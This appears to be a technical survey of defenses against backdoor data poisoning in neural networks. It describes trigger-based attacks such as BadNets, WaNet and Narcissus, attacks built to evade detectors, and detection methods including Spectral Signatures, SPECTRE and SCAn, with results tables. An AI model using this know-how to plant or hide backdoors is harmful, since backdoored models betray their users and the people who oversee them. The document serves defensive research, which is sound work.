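# Centralized backdoor defenses: detecting poisoned training samples and purifying poisoned models

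## How backdoors enter a model and what a central defender has to work with

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares it to the older kind of backdoor in a computer program, where a secret password gives the attacker privileges he should not have. An auditor can look for that kind of backdoor by reading the program's code, but a neural network has no equivalent code to read, because it learns the backdoor from training examples, as it learns everything else, and stores it all in the same numerical weights.

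Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The attacker usually picks one target class and wants the classifier to put every picture with the trigger in it. A centralized defense is for someone who has the training data or the finished model in one place. That person can look for poisoned training examples and remove them, or alter the trained model until the trigger stops working.

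### Planting a backdoor through the training data

Large training sets have many contributors, and anyone who supplies a few of the examples can supply bad ones. The simplest attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) and is named after the paper. The attacker creates poisoned samples by copying some training images, stamping the same small patch on each and changing their labels to the target class, then adds them to the training set. Ordinary training strengthens whatever features predict the label, and on the poisoned samples only the patch does, because the rest of the image matches another class. The network therefore learns to associate the patch with the target class, in addition to learning the usual features of each class. Gu and colleagues planted such a backdoor in a street-sign detector, which then classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker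 as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office after putting a yellow Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The running example is a smaller case from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). It uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. The attacker adds 250 pictures of planes to the training set, each with a small coloured mark, and labels them "bird". A network trained on this data classifies most marked planes as birds and still gets 92 to 93% of ordinary test pictures right, as a cleanly trained network does. The paper puts the attack's success rate at close to 90%, but the rate varies considerably with the mark. With 250 planes, three different marks gave 74.2%, 89.5% and 98.5%, while a single grey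 pixel that might pass for a bit of cloud needed 500 planes to reach about 90%.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, but some authors measure it within one class and others across the whole training set. Those 250 planes are about 5% of the bird class and about 0.5% of the whole training set. Larger sets need even smaller shares. Chen and colleagues poisoned a face-recognition system with 115 samples in a set of around 600,000 images, and the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

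BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that it changes the labels of the poisoned samples. Anyone who inspects the images can see that a plane labelled "bird" is wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tried a crude search for such samples in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set of 50,000 images of which 100 were poisoned, and inspected the images whose labels fitted worst. The worst 300 included about 20 poisoned images. This is a poor filter, but it finds enough poisoned images to alert the owner that something is wrong.

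A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. Simply adding the trigger to images of birds and labelling them as birds hardly works, because the network can already recognise the birds and has little need to learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues found that even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. They therefore distorted each image slightly before adding the trigger, so that a person still sees a bird but the image is harder for a network to classify, and the network relies on the trigger instead.

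Every earlier attack had used an arbitrary pattern as its trigger. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) instead computes a faint pattern that pushes images towards the inside of the target class, so that the trigger and the natural features both point to that class. The attacker needs examples from the target class and some loosely related public images, but nothing from the other classes. Poisoning 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the whole training set, is enough. In CIFAR-10 that comes to 25 images, all correctly labelled, so human inspection of the labels doesn't catch them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, poisoning 0.05% of the whole set gave 85.81% attack success, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks.

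### Fixed triggers and triggers that vary

A BadNets patch is the same on every picture. So is the pattern in Blended, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced, but it covers the whole image faintly. With $x$ the original picture, $k$ the pattern and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1, the triggered picture is

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

The attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the training data, where someone might inspect it, and a larger $\alpha$ when activating the backdoor, to raise the success rate. A defender who studies the poisoned samples may therefore see a weaker trigger than the one the attacker will use.

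*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps images slightly instead of adding a pattern to them. It generates a coarse grid of small random displacements, smooths it over the image, and applies that same warp to every image it triggers. The warp is fixed, but the pixel changes depend on the image's content, so subtracting the original from the triggered version gives a different residue each time. People asked to tell warped images from genuine ones got 28% wrong, against 7.4% for patches. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.55% of warped images, and the model classified 94.15% of ordinary ones correctly. A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describes a generator network that makes a new trigger for each image, which can't be reused on another, so a defense that searches for a single recurring pattern won't find one.

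The original WaNet attacker also runs the training, which is another way to insert a backdoor. Someone who rents out computing power or uploads a model for others to download can train on poisoned data privately and deliver only the result, or edit the weights directly. Gu and colleagues considered both outsourced training and downloaded models. Poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints both remain threats, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses them as ways to turn coding agents against their users. If the attacker did the training, the victim may never see a poisoned sample, so a defense that filters training data cannot help.

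### Why ordinary testing misses it

The normal check on a classifier is its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs it gets right. Those inputs contain no triggers, so the check never activates the backdoor. In the running example, a clean network scores 92.67% on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, and the network with the weakest of the three marks on its planes scores 92.27%, a difference of 40 pictures. Another backdoored network that Tran and colleagues trained scored 93.25%, better than the clean one, so no threshold on clean accuracy could separate the backdoored networks from the clean one.

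Trying out odd inputs doesn't help much either, because a tester would have to guess the right trigger. Chen and colleagues specified that a good attack should not respond to the wrong trigger. If the trigger is a particular pair of glasses, the face recogniser should work normally when someone wears a different pair.

Measuring a backdoor requires its trigger, which researchers have because they planted it themselves. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Definitions differ on which inputs to count, and the difference can mislead. Turner and colleagues count only inputs that do not already belong to the target class, while the formula in Abbasi and colleagues includes all inputs. Under the second definition, a clean CIFAR-10 network would show an ASR of roughly 9% if the target class were "bird", because a tenth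 of the test pictures are birds and the network recognises most of them. Even under the first definition, ordinary errors can raise a clean network's ASR above zero. For one pair of classes, the clean network of Tran and colleagues put 8% of the triggered pictures into the target class.

Two more rates describe a filter that removes training samples. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses the elimination rate for the share of poisoned samples that the filter removes, and the sacrifice rate for the share of clean samples it removes by mistake. If a filter removes 240 of the 250 marked planes and 500 of the 50,000 clean pictures, its elimination rate is 96% and its sacrifice rate is 1%. But if all 500 clean pictures were birds, the bird class would lose a tenth of its data. The rates alone don't make clear whether the ten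 remaining marked planes are enough to preserve the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues also retrain on what is left and measure ASR and clean accuracy again.

Many filters analyze the model's internal representation of each picture instead of its pixels. Qi and colleagues write a typical classifier as $F(x) = l(f(x))$, where $f$, which is most of the network, turns the input $x$ into a vector of activations, and $l$, the last linear layer, turns that vector into a label. The vector $f(x)$ is the representation of $x$, though some papers take it from a slightly earlier layer. Either way, it encodes the features the network has extracted from the picture, including those of the trigger, in far fewer numbers than there are pixels.

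### What the defender holds

Four things may be in the defender's hands, seldom all at once:

- the suspect training set, with the poisoned samples still in it;
- control of training, meaning the freedom to change the procedure, stop it early or run it twice;
- the trained weights;
- a clean reserve set, a small collection of trusted examples from the same distribution as the training data.

Papers that seem to address the same problem often give the defender different items from this list. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), for example, gives the defender full control of training but no extra samples, and the defender does not know whether the data are poisoned. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) considers two defenders of language models, one who has the data and runs the training and one who only receives a finished model. It assumes both know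 what kind of misbehaviour the attacker wants, which is a substantial advantage.

The reserve set deserves the most suspicion. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call a trusted clean set a standard assumption in the literature. A company that photographs its own products may meet it easily, but it is harder to meet for somebody who has only data from strangers. Checking a thousand pictures by hand will catch planes labelled "bird", but it will not catch Narcissus. A random sample might happen to be clean. If 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures are poisoned, a random thousand will contain none of them about six times in ten, but the defender cannot tell whether a given sample is one of the clean ones.

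What a defender holds largely settles when the defense can act.

| Stage | What the defender uses | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The suspect training set, and often a trial model trained on it | Removes suspected samples, then trains the model to be deployed |
| During training | The suspect training set and control of training | Changes the procedure so that the backdoor does not take hold |
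| After training | The trained weights, usually with a clean reserve set | Prunes or retrains parameters to remove the backdoor |

The boundary between the first two rows is blurry. To find their marked planes, Tran and colleagues need representations from a network trained on the poisoned data. They then discard that network, filter the data and train again from scratch, so the filtering comes before the final training run but depends on an earlier one. After-training methods are the most common, making up nearly 60% of the 183 published defenses that Abad and colleagues surveyed, and they are the only ones available to the buyer of a finished model. A server in federated learning, where clients keep their data and send only model updates, usually lacks the first item on the list and often others too.

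### Flagging a sample, flagging a model, repairing a model

Defenses also differ in what they produce. Sample detection searches a training set and returns a list of examples to remove. Some tools also flag inputs arriving at a deployed model, which is a different task and has a time limit. Model detection classifies a trained network as backdoored or not, which may be enough for an owner who can get a model elsewhere. Purification changes the model's parameters to remove the backdoor while preserving clean accuracy.

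The tasks are distinct, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing account of a US government research programme on backdoored models, covers detection and mitigation in separate chapters. A defender who correctly identifies a network as backdoored still does not know which of 50,250 pictures to delete, and a defender can repair a model without testing it first. The present report covers flagging samples and repairing models. It discusses flagging models where a repair method begins with that step, chiefly in trigger inversion. In this method, the defender searches for an input pattern that sends many different pictures to one class, treats it as an estimate of the trigger, and trains the model to ignore it.

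## Finding poisoned samples as a separate group in the network's activations

In the running example, the network labels both the birds and the marked planes "bird", but it recognises the birds by their shape and plumage, and the planes by the mark. The two groups' representations should therefore lie in different places even though the groups share a label. Researchers call this assumption latent separability. Qi and colleagues define it to mean that the clean and poisoned samples of the target class form separate clusters, while each other class forms a single cluster. Defenders rely on both conditions because they do not know which class the attacker chose and have to search them all.

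### Same label, different reasons

The usual argument that poisoned and clean samples separate in the activations comes from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The network labels a clean bird "bird" because it detects bird features, but it gives a marked plane the same label because it detects plane features together with the mark. Qi and colleagues add two reasons why the difference should be large. A marked plane still has all its plane features, so the network has to learn a signal for the mark that is strong enough to outweigh them, and only poisoned samples carry this signal. The network can also learn the backdoor as a shortcut unrelated to its main task, and then nothing in training draws the two groups together. The argument also applies to clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned samples are correctly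 labeled, because these attacks also make the network rely on the trigger.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, tested how well the trigger works on its own. They poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with 200 images (0.5% of the data), all from one class of sign, and then pasted the trigger on random images that belonged to no class. The network assigned at least 98.7% of these to the target class. It had clearly learned to respond to the trigger alone, even though the poisoned samples contained the trigger only on that one class of sign.

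There is also some theory. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a very small model exactly. The data are two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, and the attacker shifts a share $\pi$ of one class in a trigger direction and flips the labels. The classifier is a single neuron,

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c,$$

whose squared term responds to inputs that extend far along the direction $u$. Training on clean data sets $\beta$ to zero. Training on poisoned data makes $\beta$ nonzero, in proportion to $\pi$, as long as $u$ overlaps with the trigger direction. The poison thus creates a trigger detector that the clean model lacks, while clean accuracy changes only by an amount of order $\pi^2$. Seddik and Seddik fix $u$ at its best value for most of the analysis, but when they train it too, the overlap reaches 60 to 95% of the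 maximum. One neuron is a long way from a deep network, so I would not lean on this heavily.

In real networks, poisoned samples often form a separate group from clean ones, but not always. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) examined seven backdoored models and found this separation in some but not others, depending on the trigger and the architecture.

The four methods below start the same way. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training sample through it, sorts the representations by label and searches each class for a second group. Tran and colleagues tried searching the raw pixels instead and found the signal too weak. A small mark changes a few of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, while two pictures of birds may differ in nearly all of them, and the mark becomes prominent only in a trained network's representations.

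### Splitting each class in two

Activation Clustering, the method of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, looks for the second group directly. It uses the activations of the last hidden layer because earlier layers mostly encode low-level features that add noise. Distances become uninformative in spaces with very many dimensions, so it reduces each activation vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well. It then runs 2-means on each class. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

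Because 2-means splits even a clean class into two clusters, the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them consists of poisoned samples. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three tests.

Exclusionary reclassification trains a new network without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify the samples in that cluster. The new network was not trained on marked planes labeled "bird", so it will mostly classify them as planes, while it will mostly classify ordinary birds as birds. The method counts the samples classified as their given label ($l$) and those classified as the most frequent other class ($p$). It treats the cluster as poisoned when $l/p$ falls below a threshold, which is 1 by default.

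The relative-size test takes less computation. Clean classes tend to split into roughly equal halves, while a class with 10% poisoned samples splits into about 10% and 90%. A defender who believes the attacker cannot have poisoned more than a given share of a class can therefore flag any cluster smaller than that share.

The third test uses the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other cluster. The score is high when two clusters fit the data well and near zero when they overlap. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

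Reclassification was clearly the best of the three tests on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. Its ratio never exceeded 0.13 for a poisoned cluster and never fell below 3.5 for a clean one. The other two tests gave similar results for some poisoned and clean classes. A clean class of handwritten fours split 30 to 70, almost exactly like a class of warning signs with 30% poison. The warning-sign class had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without the poison. Reclassification requires another training run for each cluster that the defender wants to check.

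The clustering itself was nearly perfect on all three datasets:

- On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacker inverts a few pixels in the corner of an image and labels each digit as the next one up. Clustering sorted 99.97% of the samples correctly.
- On LISA, a set of American traffic signs, the poisoned samples are stop signs with a sticky note, labelled as speed limits. Clustering sorted all of them correctly.
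- On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the attacker appends the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labels them negative. Clustering again made no mistakes.

Clustering the raw pixels of MNIST gave 58.6% accuracy, while labeling every image clean would have given about 90%.

These conditions favour the defense, though, because the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the target class in every case, and on LISA no backdoor worked at 10% or below. Rare poison is harder for 2-means to find, since the algorithm favours the split that most reduces the spread within clusters. Cutting a bell-shaped clean group down the middle removes about 64% of its variance along the widest direction, while splitting off a poisoned share $\varepsilon$ at distance $\Delta$ removes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. For plain 2-means, without the earlier reduction to ten components, the poison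 must therefore lie about 2.7 standard deviations from the clean samples for the second split to remove more variance at a share of 10%, and about 8 at a share of 1%.

2-means can separate poisoned samples even in a class with natural subgroups, though it could split the class along those instead. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, and still sorted 99.9% of the samples correctly. Their explanation is that the network had to learn to tell a 4 from a 7 or an 8, but not a 7 from an 8, because those shared a label. The poisoned samples lay close to the clean images of their true classes.

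Once the defender has found the poisoned samples, they can delete them and retrain the network. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also tried giving the poisoned samples their true labels and continuing to train the same network, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. On MNIST with a third of the data poisoned, this took 14 passes over the relabelled samples, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset. Error on a mixture of clean and triggered test images fell from over 31% in every class to 1.6% or less.

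### Looking along the direction of greatest spread

Tran and colleagues do without clusters. Their method, Spectral Signatures, gives every sample a score and removes the highest scorers. It needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, and treats each class as follows:

1. Compute the average representation $\hat R$ of the class and subtract it from each representation $R(x_i)$.
2. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction along which the representations spread out most.
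3. Give each sample the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the upper bound.

The defender then retrains the network from scratch on the remaining pictures. With a bound of 250, the method removes 375 pictures from each class of CIFAR-10, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean.

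The method works if the poison determines the direction $v$, and a lemma in the paper gives a condition for that. Let the clean representations have mean $\mu_D$ and the poisoned ones $\mu_W$, let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold on the distance from the overall mean along $v$ separates the groups, with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each on the wrong side.

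The proof has two steps. Write $\Delta = \mu_D-\mu_W$. The covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

where the first two terms are the spread within the groups and the third comes from the gap between them. Along the line joining the two means, the variance is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. The variance along $v$ must be at least as large, since $v$ is the direction of greatest variance. But the groups' own spread contributes at most $\sigma^2$ to it, so the rest has to come from the gap:

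$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2 \le \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 .$$

Putting in the lemma's condition gives $\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 \ge \tfrac23\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 4\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. Seen along $v$, then, the two means are at least $2\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ apart.

The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the fraction of any group lying further than $s$ from its mean along a given direction by $\sigma^2/s^2$. With $s=\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$, all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group lies within $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ of its own mean, and the two means are at least twice that far apart. When poison is rare, the overall mean is almost the same as the clean mean, so clean samples get low scores and poisoned ones get high scores. If at most 5% of the samples are poisoned, a single threshold fits between the two sets of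 scores.

The condition is demanding. The means must lie about $11\sigma$ apart at $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and about $24.5\sigma$ apart at 1%. The required distance halves only if the amount of poison quadruples, so an attacker trying to avoid detection benefits from poisoning few samples.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection can work even when it isn't met. Chebyshev's inequality covers every possible distribution, so it allows up to 11% of a group to lie more than three standard deviations from its mean, compared with 0.3% for a bell curve. The paper's measurements suggest how much stricter the condition is than it needs to be. For birds alone, the three largest singular values of the centred representations are 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With planes carrying a single grey pixel added to the class, they are 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The second and third values are now close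 to the original first and second, so the planes have added a new top direction and moved the others down a place.

The planes also shift the class average by 6.19. If there are 500 planes, the number this trigger needs, that shift is an eleventh of the distance between the planes' mean and the birds' mean, so the distance is about 68. The birds' standard deviation along their widest direction is about 17, so the groups are only about $4\sigma$ apart, while the lemma requires $8\sigma$ at this share of planes. The scores of the two groups were still clearly separated.

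Retraining removed the backdoor in practice. Across 36 attacks on the main architecture, the success rate after retraining was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. The hardest case was the weakest of the three marks in the running example, where the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned planes. These were too few to plant the backdoor again, since the retrained network classified only 2.0% of marked planes as birds, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The weakest backdoor was probably the hardest to filter because a network that relies less on the mark gives the filter a weaker signal to detect.

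A reviewer of the paper by Tran and colleagues also raised the problem of natural subgroups, objecting in a published review that a class such as "mammals" contains bears, dogs and cats, whose means also differ. The paper includes a test with cats and dogs merged into one class of pets, and the filter removed every poisoned car image from it. The reviewer remained unconvinced about strongly divided classes, and also pointed out that nobody had tried to design an attack against the method.

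### Measuring the spread of the clean samples alone

The direction of greatest spread may be unrelated to the poison. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested Spectral Signatures on a similar attack, in which 250 pictures of trucks each had one coloured pixel and the label "deer". Spectral Signatures removed 375 pictures, but only 103 of them were poisoned, and the attack still worked 88% of the time after retraining. When the attack used 125 poisoned pictures, Spectral Signatures found none of them.

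Suppose, for example, that the clean samples have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A and 1 along direction B, and that the poisoned samples, 5% of the class, differ from them only by a shift of 8 along B. The total variance is 100 along A and $1 + 0.05\times0.95\times 8^2$, or about 4, along B. Spectral Signatures therefore uses A, where the two groups look identical, even though their means are eight clean standard deviations apart along B.

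Whitening fixes this by rescaling the data so that the clean samples have the same variance in every direction. In the example, it divides the data by 10 along A and leaves B unchanged. The total variance is then 1 along A and about 4 along B, so B becomes the top direction and the poisoned samples become detectable.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean samples, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. Whitening with the mixture's covariance would shrink B by its inflated spread too, leaving a variance of 1 in every direction, so none would stand out. SPECTRE instead uses robust estimation, which aims to recover the mean and covariance of the majority despite a small share of arbitrary outliers. The algorithm computes the covariance of all the samples and looks for a quadratic function of the data that varies more than it would if the data were Gaussian with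 that covariance. If it finds one, it discards the samples with the most extreme values of that function and starts again. If the clean data are Gaussian and there are enough samples, the resulting estimates are provably close to the true mean and covariance.

The number of samples needed to estimate the covariance grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 dimensions but only 5,000 clean samples per class. They therefore first project the representations onto their top $k$ singular directions. If $k$ is too small, the projection may lose the direction that separates the poison. If it is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean data have heavy tails, and the estimate fails. SPECTRE tries a range of values. For each, it removes the suspected samples, whitens all the data with the covariance of the rest, and computes the average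 outlier score. It keeps the $k$ with the highest average, because correctly identified poison should look extreme next to the remaining data. The same comparison across classes identifies the target class, and it was correct in every test where the attack had succeeded more than a third of the time.

The outlier score is the last ingredient. One could use the squared length of each whitened vector, which counts all directions equally, or its squared projection on the top direction, as Spectral Signatures does. Length works badly when the poison stands out along only one direction, because the others drown it out. The projection works badly when the poison spreads along many. The quantum entropy score is a compromise. For a whitened vector $\tilde h$ it is

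$$\tau = \frac{\tilde h^\top Q\,\tilde h}{\operatorname{Tr} Q}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened data. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the squared length (divided by $k$), and letting $\alpha$ grow without limit gives the projection. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$, which gives the top direction a weight of $e^4$, or about 55 times that of a direction with the normal variance of 1. In one attack with 500 poisoned samples, the length missed 3 of them, the projection missed 118, and the compromise missed none.

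An ablation tested the contribution of whitening on an attack that again used 250 poisoned samples, but divided them among three pixels and showed all three together at test time, which weakens the signal along any single direction. The method found none of the poisoned samples without whitening, 119 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance of the mixture, and 245 when it used the robust estimate. On the trucks with a single pixel, the full method removed 249 of the 250 poisoned samples and reduced the attack's success rate to 0.1%, but it missed most of the poison for some other pairs of classes.

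### Learning normal variation from the other classes

SPECTRE estimates what clean samples look like from a class that may be poisoned. SCAn instead uses a reserved set of clean samples covering all the classes. Tang and colleagues designed it for attacks in which the trigger works only on images from a chosen source class, which makes clean and poisoned samples much harder to tell apart.

SCAn treats a representation as the sum of an identity and a variation,

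$$r = \mu_t + e .$$

The identity $\mu_t$ is the same for every sample of class $t$. SCAn assumes that the variation $e$, which covers things like lighting and pose, follows the same distribution in all classes. For example, a smile changes different people's faces in much the same way. The assumption is less obviously true of CIFAR-10 classes such as birds and planes, but SCAn did well on that dataset too.

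An expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates the shared covariance of the variation, $S_e$, from the reserve set. The algorithm splits each representation into identity and variation using the current covariances, recomputes the covariances from the result, and repeats.

SCAn then tries to divide each class of the suspect training set into two subgroups with different identities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ but the same variation. It starts with a random division, estimates the two identities, and computes the direction $S_e^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$, which best separates two groups with that covariance. It then reassigns each sample according to which side of the resulting boundary it falls on, and repeats these steps until the division stops changing. Like whitening in SPECTRE, multiplying by $S_e^{-1}$ discounts directions in which clean samples vary a lot.

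Next comes a likelihood-ratio test of two groups against one. Its statistic is

$$J_t = \sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_e^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^\top S_e^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big],$$

where $\mu_j$ is the identity of the subgroup to which $r$ belongs. It measures how much closer the samples lie to their centres, in units of normal variation, when the class has two centres instead of one. Two centres nearly always fit somewhat better, so SCAn compares the classes with each other. It flags a class whose $J_t$, after normalisation, differs from the median by more than $e^2\approx 7.4$ times the typical deviation.

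Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers with source-specific triggers. At a setting that caught 95% of the target classes, it flagged 0.15% of the clean classes. On a face dataset, where each person is a class, those with both baby and adult photographs had raised scores, as expected for classes with natural subgroups, but scored well below the poisoned classes.

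The comparison between classes assumes that most of them are clean. With a reserve set equal to 1% of the training data, SCAn began to miss target classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class. With a reserve set of 18%, it handled 21 targets out of 43. On a large set of everyday photographs, targeting more than half the classes cut the model's accuracy on clean images from 76.3% to 71.1%, a drop that an owner might notice. Tang and colleagues evaluated the method only on images.

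### What the defender must know beforehand

Beyond the suspect training set and a network trained on it, the four methods have different requirements.

| Method | What the defender supplies | What it assumes about the clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | A threshold; for the relative-size test, an upper bound on the poisoned share of a class | They do not split into distinct groups of their own |
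| Spectral Signatures | An upper bound on the number of poisoned samples | Their spread is small compared with their distance from the poison |
| SPECTRE | An estimate of the number of poisoned samples | They are roughly Gaussian after projection |
| SCAn | A clean reserve set | They vary in the same way in every class, and most classes are clean |

The bound on the number of poisoned samples is hard to set, because the attacker chooses that number and has no reason to reveal it. If the defender of the running example guesses 100, Spectral Signatures removes 150 pictures from the bird class and leaves at least 100 marked planes, even if the scores separate poisoned pictures from clean ones perfectly. If the guess is too high, the method discards clean data, and it removes its full quota even from a dataset with no poison in it. Moderate errors matter less. Hayase and colleagues varied the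 number of samples that SPECTRE removes and found that the share of poison it caught changed little once it had removed as many samples as the attacker had inserted.

Activation Clustering with the reclassification test avoids the guess but requires extra training runs. SCAn avoids it by using a small reserve set of trusted data. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, 0.3% of the training data was enough, and the method still worked when the attacker had poisoned up to 17% of the reserve images in each class. If only a few training samples are poisoned, a random selection would therefore usually be clean enough for SCAn, even if nobody could identify the poisoned images by eye.

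## Whether poisoned samples must look different from clean ones

All four detectors depend on latent separability. The usual argument for it has three steps:

1. The network learns the trigger as a dominant signal.
2. It learns to respond to the trigger separately from its main task.
3. The marked planes and the birds therefore end up in different places in representation space.

Experiments support the first two steps for simple attacks. The third does not follow from them.

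### From a strong trigger to a separate group

In the traffic-sign experiments of Tang and colleagues, a trigger's success depended more on the variety of the poisoned images than on their number. When all 200 poisoned images came from one class of sign, the trigger worked on 99.6% of images in that class and on almost every random image with no sign in it, but on only 54.6% of images across all the classes. The trigger nearly always determines the label when no sign is present, but the features of a sign it never appeared on in training often override it. Poisoning 200 images from each of ten classes raised the overall success rate to 95.8%, while taking all 2,000 images from a single class raised it only to 67.1%.

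An attacker can also design a backdoor in which the trigger does not dominate the network's decision. In one source-specific backdoor, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the chosen class and 4.7% of the others, so the network must have been using the rest of the image as well. Tang and colleagues plotted the representations along their two directions of greatest spread and found the poisoned and clean samples mixed together. However, a two-dimensional plot can miss separation in other directions. Qi and colleagues later tested SPECTRE and SCAn on this type of attack, and both removed all the poisoned samples, so poisoned and clean samples can still be separable when the trigger does not dominate.

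The best evidence that networks learn a backdoor separately from the main task comes from Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, changed the labels to the target class and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The more poisoned images a network had trained on, the more strongly it assigned other poisoned images to the target class, but its output on clean images stayed the same. The backdoor and the main task hardly affected each other, at least for this simple trigger.

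The gap in the argument is between these two steps and the conclusion. Write the representation of a marked plane as $f(x)+\delta$, where $f(x)$ is the representation of the same plane without the mark. The last layer scores each class $i$ with a weight vector $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$, so "bird" beats "plane" when

$$(w_{\text{bird}}-w_{\text{plane}})^\top\big(f(x)+\delta\big) + b_{\text{bird}}-b_{\text{plane}} > 0.$$

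This requires the marked plane to cross the boundary between planes and birds, but not to end up anywhere in particular on the birds' side. A very large $\delta$ carries it past the birds into a region of its own, and a smaller one may leave it among them. Training often produces the large shift, but the attack can succeed without it.

Even ordinary attacks sometimes produce the smaller shift. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, samples poisoned by the Blended attack formed a separate group from clean ones in a ResNet-18 network but mixed with them in a GoogLeNet, although both networks were trained on CIFAR-10. The evidence is again two-dimensional plots, so it shows that the separation is less visible in GoogLeNet, not necessarily that it is absent.

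### Four detectors against eight attacks

Qi and colleagues ran all four detectors on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned samples, or 0.3% of the training set. Six of the attacks came from earlier papers, and Qi and colleagues designed the other two to evade detectors of this kind. The table gives the elimination rates, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
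|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Blended | 0.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| ISSBA (a different trigger for each image) | 0.0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| Dynamic (a different trigger for each image) | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Source-specific | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| First evasive attack | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
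| Second evasive attack | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE did very well on the six ordinary attacks. It discarded about 0.2% of the clean images, roughly 100, and after retraining none of these attacks worked more than 7.7% of the time. The three older methods were uneven. Several of their averages are close to a third or two thirds, probably because they found nearly all the poison in one or two of the three runs and none in the rest.

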